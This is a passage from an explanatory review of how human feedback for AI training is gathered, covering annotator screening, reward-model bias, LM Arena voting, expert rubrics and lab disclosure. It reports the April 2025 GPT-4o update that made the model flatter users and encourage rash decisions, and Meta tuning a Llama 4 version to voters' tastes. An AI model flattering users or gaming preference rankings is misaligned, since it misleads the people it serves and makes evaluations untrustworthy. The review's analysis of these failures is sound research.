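The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, but the researchers still screened them. During training, about 9% of tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave. Auditors also read samples of the written explanations and looked for copied or AI-written text. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, but none of the checks they describe tested whether annotators shared the researchers'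 preferences. A developer can therefore remove careless annotators without filtering by opinion.

Meta's pool of annotators still didn't match the public, even though the company paid $28–90 an hour and recruited a second time to reach the groups it had missed. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and often needed help by video call. Annotators everywhere had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors needed to read the explanations. In the United States, about 42% of annotators had at least some graduate education and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier.

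The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't also balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

In early audits, researchers gave language models opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Later researchers found that models' multiple-choice answers often don't match what they write when they answer freely. Polls also don't measure how people want an assistant to respond.

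Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the same Pew questions to audit seven open reward models. A reward model scores answers instead of writing them, so it can't refuse a question or reply off topic, as an assistant can. Elle had each model score every possible answer to 493 questions, then converted the scores to percentages. For a question with three answers, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

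Elle then measured how far those percentages would have to shift along the scale of answers to match a group's. If the group splits 50%, 25% and 25%, the score is about 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Elle did this for 60 groups and ranked them by how well each model matched them.

The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but only 0.42 for levels of education, so the finding about education is less secure.

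Elle also tried telling the reward models whose views to represent, for example by adding that the person answering was born female. This had little effect and often made the match worse. A developer probably can't correct a skewed reward model just by describing the missing group.

The match depends on both which answers a model favours and how widely it spreads its scores. If the scores in the example were 4, 2 and 0, the order would be the same, but the percentages would be 87%, 12% and 2%, and the match would fall to about 0.70. A model with nearly equal scores will look closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, even if it has no leaning of its own. This effect may explain some of the group rankings. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, and the models were trained to score replies to users rather than survey answers.

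### The largest group in the pool

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small language models with people who had rated how offensive online comments were. The main test used raters recruited from many regions, with about 32 ratings per comment. The largest group identified was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

They started with "ghost" predictions, which are ratings that a model gave but no human annotator did. They summarized how far the model was from human opinion in those cases, and did the same for each annotator. They found the quarter of annotators whose summaries most resembled the model's. If an annotator's group made no difference, about 25% of every group would fall in that quarter.

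When the researchers built the models' summaries from three other collections of posts, about 21–22% of the young African men fell in the closest quarter, the lowest share of the ten groups compared. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, at about 28–29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more people from a group isn't enough to make models match its views.

The evidence for this is weak. A share of 21–22% is about 36 of the 169 men, and chance alone could easily explain the difference from the expected 42. The result was nearly the same for every model and collection, but these were not independent tests, because the same 169 men appeared each time. On the pool's own comments, the group came last for only two of the four models. The gap was large for one of those two, the smallest Llama model, where only 13% of the men were in the closest quarter. For the larger Llama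 model, 27% were, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance.

More importantly, the pool tested these models but didn't train them, so the study can't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on those 169 men's ratings. It does show that some models can match a group poorly even when that group is a large part of the developer's testing pool.

### Other sources of skew

An audit measures a finished model, so it can't show by itself whether the annotators caused a skew. The best evidence that a skew can come from the pretrained model instead is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The study gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded their scores for every word or word fragment in their vocabularies. Two of the reward models had been trained by the same developer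 on the same comparisons, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama model preferred "Freedom".

The pattern held across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma did. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before anyone had trained them on human feedback.

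They then trained their own reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove that gap, and even then both versions still differed from one built on Qwen, an Alibaba model.

OpenAI's summarization project had only about 65,000 comparisons, so a base model's leanings could plausibly persist after training on that many. But Christian and colleagues trained only small models and mostly tested one-word answers. Few comparisons require annotators to judge directly whether freedom matters more than love, and a base model's leanings probably matter most where annotators' choices provide little information.

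The annotators also seem unlikely to explain the similar rankings in Elle's audit, because one of the seven reward models came from the Safe RLHF project, which used crowdworkers, while another learned from GPT-4's preferences. Lai and colleagues suspect that pretraining caused the mismatch in their study too, because models from Meta and Alibaba gave such similar results, but they didn't test this.

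A model's apparent values can change with the language of the request, even when the annotators are the same. In the Meta study, some models' answers leaned more toward traditional and survival values in Hindi than in English. When a small Llama model was asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, its English answer emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi answer emphasized free access, accuracy and saving time.

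Developers' instructions can also reward a habit such as InstructGPT's hedging, and Ziems and colleagues note that even the filters used to select good training text can reflect the developers' values.

To find the cause of a skew, a developer has to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Annotators | Have a different pool judge the same answers under the same instructions |
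| Instructions | Give similar people the same answers with different instructions |
| Answers offered | Have the same people choose among more varied answers |
| Base model | Train a different base model on the same comparisons |

The last test is the cheapest because it reuses labels the developer has already paid for, so it makes sense to run it before replacing the annotators.

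## Experience with user clicks, open voting and paid experts since 2023

Even loosely selected annotators have usually signed up to judge answers, but a developer can also learn from any user who clicks a feedback button. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

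ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that turned these clicks into an additional reward signal. OpenAI trains its models on several such signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

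The new version praised users too much, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, though none measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who know its rules for model behaviour well, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

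The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both. The expert testers did better, which is a point in favour of a small group that knows what the developer wants. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine, and the testers' main concern this time was tone and style.

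It's also unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, three days later, attributed it to several changes and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified it. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals or release a version of the model trained without the thumbs ratings.

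Even if the thumb ratings were the main cause, the episode would be weak evidence about paid crowds. A user who clicks a thumb is rating a single reply and is also the person the model is flattering. If a user says they are quitting their job to sell candles and the assistant calls this a brilliant plan, the user may well click thumbs-up. A paid annotator who sees the same reply next to a more careful one has instructions to follow and no personal stake in the plan. Anthropic's 2022 workers fall somewhere in between, since they judged replies to their own messages but had guidance on what to reward.

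### Who votes on LM Arena

On LM Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, members of the public write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and publishes a ranking that the AI industry and the press follow closely.

Nobody pays Chatbot Arena's voters or tests them before they start. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reports about 90,000 voters by January 2024, compared with 143 people in Anthropic's published dataset. The platform's team expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the users as leaning toward developers. It mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions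 about *Star Trek* and none that referred to Chaucer.

Different groups of people can rank models differently. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and politics, and had them compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those over 55. The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants like these, so they have an interest in finding fault with volunteers, but PRISM also found that rankings depend on who is asked.

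To check how carefully unpaid voters judge, graduate students at Berkeley rejudged a random sample of the voters' battles for the founding paper, without seeing the models' names. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts online. Every battle compared GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with one of two weaker models.

| Weaker model | Voter and student agree | Two students agree | Voters prefer GPT-4 Turbo | Students prefer GPT-4 Turbo |
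|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73–78% | 90% | 81% | 87–89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74–83% | 79% | 76% | 83–89% |

If the students were right and voters erred only at random, the earlier formula for flipped labels implies that roughly 9–13% of votes were wrong, which is within the usual range for paid annotation. But these were easy comparisons, and *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between voters and students to voters overlooking factual errors. If voters tend to miss the same errors, collecting more votes won't correct for them.

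Careless voters are hard to identify individually. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a careless vote often looks just like a vote on two answers that are hard to tell apart. The platform's founders tested a statistical method for spotting abnormal users, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times, on 25 abnormal users and 25 normal ones. Its stricter setting flagged 14 people, 13 of whom were abnormal, and missed the other 12 abnormal users.

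A much smaller site filtered votes by reading time instead. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes four days of voting at an AI conference and online, during which the organizers counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention tests in which one answer was off topic. Someone who skims can easily spot an off-topic answer, so passing may be weak evidence that a voter read closely enough to notice a wrong date.

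### What voters reward

Voters respond to style as well as content. Arena, the company behind the site, used an AI model to classify the tone of answers. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. An earlier Arena analysis, from 2024, found that adjusting for length and formatting lowered the rank of some small models and raised that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

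The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes there, taking into account which models had written the answers. They expressed each feature in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically differ:

| Feature | Increase in odds of winning, per standard deviation | What this does to an even contest |
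|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% to 46.1% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% to 47.4% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% to 48.0% |

These advantages are small in any one vote but add up over a ranking. When the researchers adjusted for all the features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with other tests of ability and found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete, so a developer who trains on such votes and removes every effect of style could also remove some of what people legitimately want.

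Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million LM Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

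The increase also appeared within the votes of the same person, or at least the same network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. People had probably got used to better models. The researchers couldn't see the prompts, so they could check whether questions had become harder only through labels such as language and difficulty.

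Choices between answers were steadier, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. This favours comparisons over ratings as training data. Like a "both are bad" vote, a thumbs-down doesn't compare one answer with another, so a thumbs-down from 2024 may reflect a higher standard than one from 2023. A developer who combines ratings from different periods could keep collecting ratings of a few unchanged models and use them to correct for the drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

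### Tuning a model to the voters

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena. The site's operators later complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head battles, which showed that the special version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, 2025). The downloadable version, which the site added later, ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin.

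Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Either way, a developer had learned what this crowd liked and produced more of it. In Arena's own analysis, the experimental version dropped in rank after adjustments for formatting, tone and emoji.

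Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before the Llama 4 release. Developers could try many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and several of these colleagues work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

Picking the best of many scores can help partly through luck. If 50 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high. Arena gives about the same figure for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead on the site's scale means winning 51.6% of battles instead of 50%. Arena also objects that a simulated gain of over 100 points, which would mean winning 64%, rested on arbitrarily chosen numbers.

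The second advantage is that voters may prefer one version, and this advantage will remain after new votes come in. Arena thinks this is good because it helps developers find their best models. That is true only to the extent that voters' tastes match what other users need.

To measure how specific the gains can be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from LM Arena battles. As that share rose, the model's win rate against a Llama model on a set of hard prompts from the site went from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge in many subjects, did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena points out that an AI model, not its voters, judged the first test. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can become much better at answering what one group of people asks without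 becoming more knowledgeable.

### Finding the attentive users

Users know best what they meant by their own questions, but they have no reason to choose between answers carefully, and a developer can't give them gold questions while they work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a solution for products that sometimes show users two answers and have them pick the better one.

Their idea is to take the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be stronger. Someone who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. They write this as:

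probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (m − 1/2)

Here m is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model. The developer can estimate it from a few dozen comparisons by its own engineers or language experts. Attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If m is 74%, a user with attentiveness 1 chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and one with attentiveness 0.2 only about 55% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each user's record to estimate that user's attentiveness. The developer trains only on labels from the more attentive users.

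Distinguishing the two kinds of user takes a fair number of clicks. With 50 comparisons per person, a cutoff halfway between those two users would misclassify about one in twelve of each kind.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the careful choices and coin tosses supplied the rest. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their labels with direct preference optimization. The table shows how often the trained model beat its earlier self:

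| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | No filter | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last row serves as a check. When neither model is stronger, the users' choices don't reveal how attentive they are, so the filter doesn't help. Cai and Li also found that a stricter filter worked better when more users were careless, but removing too many users left too little data.

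Like the earlier formula with a reliability number for each annotator, this one can make users with unusual tastes look careless. The simulation couldn't show this, because every simulated user either agreed with the reward model or chose at random. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a careful reader who wants short ones may fail the test, while someone who always clicks the longer answer without reading it will pass. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if taste varies with the subject, but less if two people want different answers to the same question.

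### From crowdworkers to professionals

Paid annotation has moved toward more qualified people and more testing. When Meta hired annotators for Llama 2 in 2023, it tested them on grammar, reading comprehension, writing, handling sensitive topics and grading answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that these tests seem to have been for people who wrote example answers, and that it's unclear whether the people who compared answers took them.

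By 2025, some employers wanted specialists. Business Insider reported in September of that year that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 annotators, mostly generalists, soon after asking staff to take tests in fields such as coding, finance and medicine. The company said it would expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold.

Recruitment firms supply many of these people. Mercor, one of the best known, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day. If those figures are accurate, each contractor earned an average of about $50 a day, or roughly an hour's pay at professional rates. Either most of them work only occasionally, or a minority does most of the work, as in Anthropic's crowd. The size of a firm's network is therefore a poor measure of how many people shape a particular model.

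The experts' task has changed too. A doctor who compares two answers reveals only which one is better, and can make few comparisons in an hour. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 doctors instead helped write scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations. For a question about a feverish baby, a doctor might award points for asking the baby's age and subtract them for recommending the wrong dose. An AI model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

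HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of list as a reward in training. They can score any number of new answers against the list without more work from the doctor, and other doctors can read it and object to particular items. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 idea of having annotators describe faults was an early step toward such lists.

Developers who use written criteria still have to choose who writes them. The writer decides what counts and how much, so one doctor's priorities may affect far more answers than one crowdworker's click would. Answers also earn credit only for what the writer thought to include. If no item covers whether links work, an answer with invented links can get full marks. On questions such as how blunt a doctor should be with a frightened patient, consistent scores can hide disagreement about the best answer.

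### Annotators who ask an AI

Paid annotators can save time by having a chatbot do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated a summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site where Anthropic found most of its workers. They used keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30% when workers had no instructions about using AI. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

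That resemblance undermines the main reason for recruiting a varied crowd. Suppose 30% of annotators copy the verdict of the same chatbot and the rest judge independently, with equal accuracy. Two random annotators will both be copying 9% of the time, so their errors have a correlation of 0.09. A crowd of thousands, however varied in age and location, counts as no more than 11 independent people by the earlier formula for the effective number of judges.

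Those studies involved writing tasks, and people may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to click one of two short answers. The temptation grows when annotators must explain their choices or write scoring criteria, as professionals increasingly do.

An agreement test may not catch annotators who copy their answers from a chatbot. In the LM Arena check, GPT-4 agreed with the Berkeley students on 76–81% of battles, about as often as the human voters did. An applicant who pasted each test question into a chatbot of that quality could have passed a 75% cutoff. A screened pool may therefore contain copied judgements as well, and if it does, its high agreement rate would be partly due to people asking the same model.

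### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders know much less about today's annotators than about those of 2022. Chalkidis read the public documentation for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and looked for answers to ten questions about how developers had chosen their models' objectives and collected human feedback. Most of the answers came from early papers:

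| Model family | What early documents disclose about annotators | What later documents add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 40 contractors, their screening and a survey of their backgrounds | Nothing from GPT-4 onward |
| Claude | Recruitment, lack of screening by agreement, and a survey of backgrounds | Anthropic works with several "data work platforms" that manage the workers |
| Llama | Tests for some workers, but no headcount or backgrounds | Nothing about selection |
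| Gemini | Attention to diversity in "certain" projects, without details | Nothing about selection |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing about selection | Nothing about selection |

Anthropic's later statement lists the kinds of work these people do, including choosing between answers and trying to provoke harmful ones. It doesn't say how many there are, where they live or what tests they take. The most recent documents in the survey don't say whether or how the developers still use human comparisons.

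Chalkidis accepts that commercial secrecy may be one cause but suspects that others matter more. Developers now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities, they may have changed little about how they collect feedback, and AI-generated data has replaced much of the human data. Only the last would make annotators less important, and readers can't tell how much of the human data has been replaced in a particular model.

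Without this information, nobody outside the company can check whether an annotator pool was diverse, whether the developer removed people for carelessness or for their opinions, or whether a high agreement rate came from easy questions. Publishing the labels helps even more than describing the people. Claude is the only one of the six model families with public preference data, and those comparisons date from 2022. Outside researchers have searched them for mislabelled answers and conflicting instructions, but they can't do this with the labels used to train GPT-5 or Claude 4.
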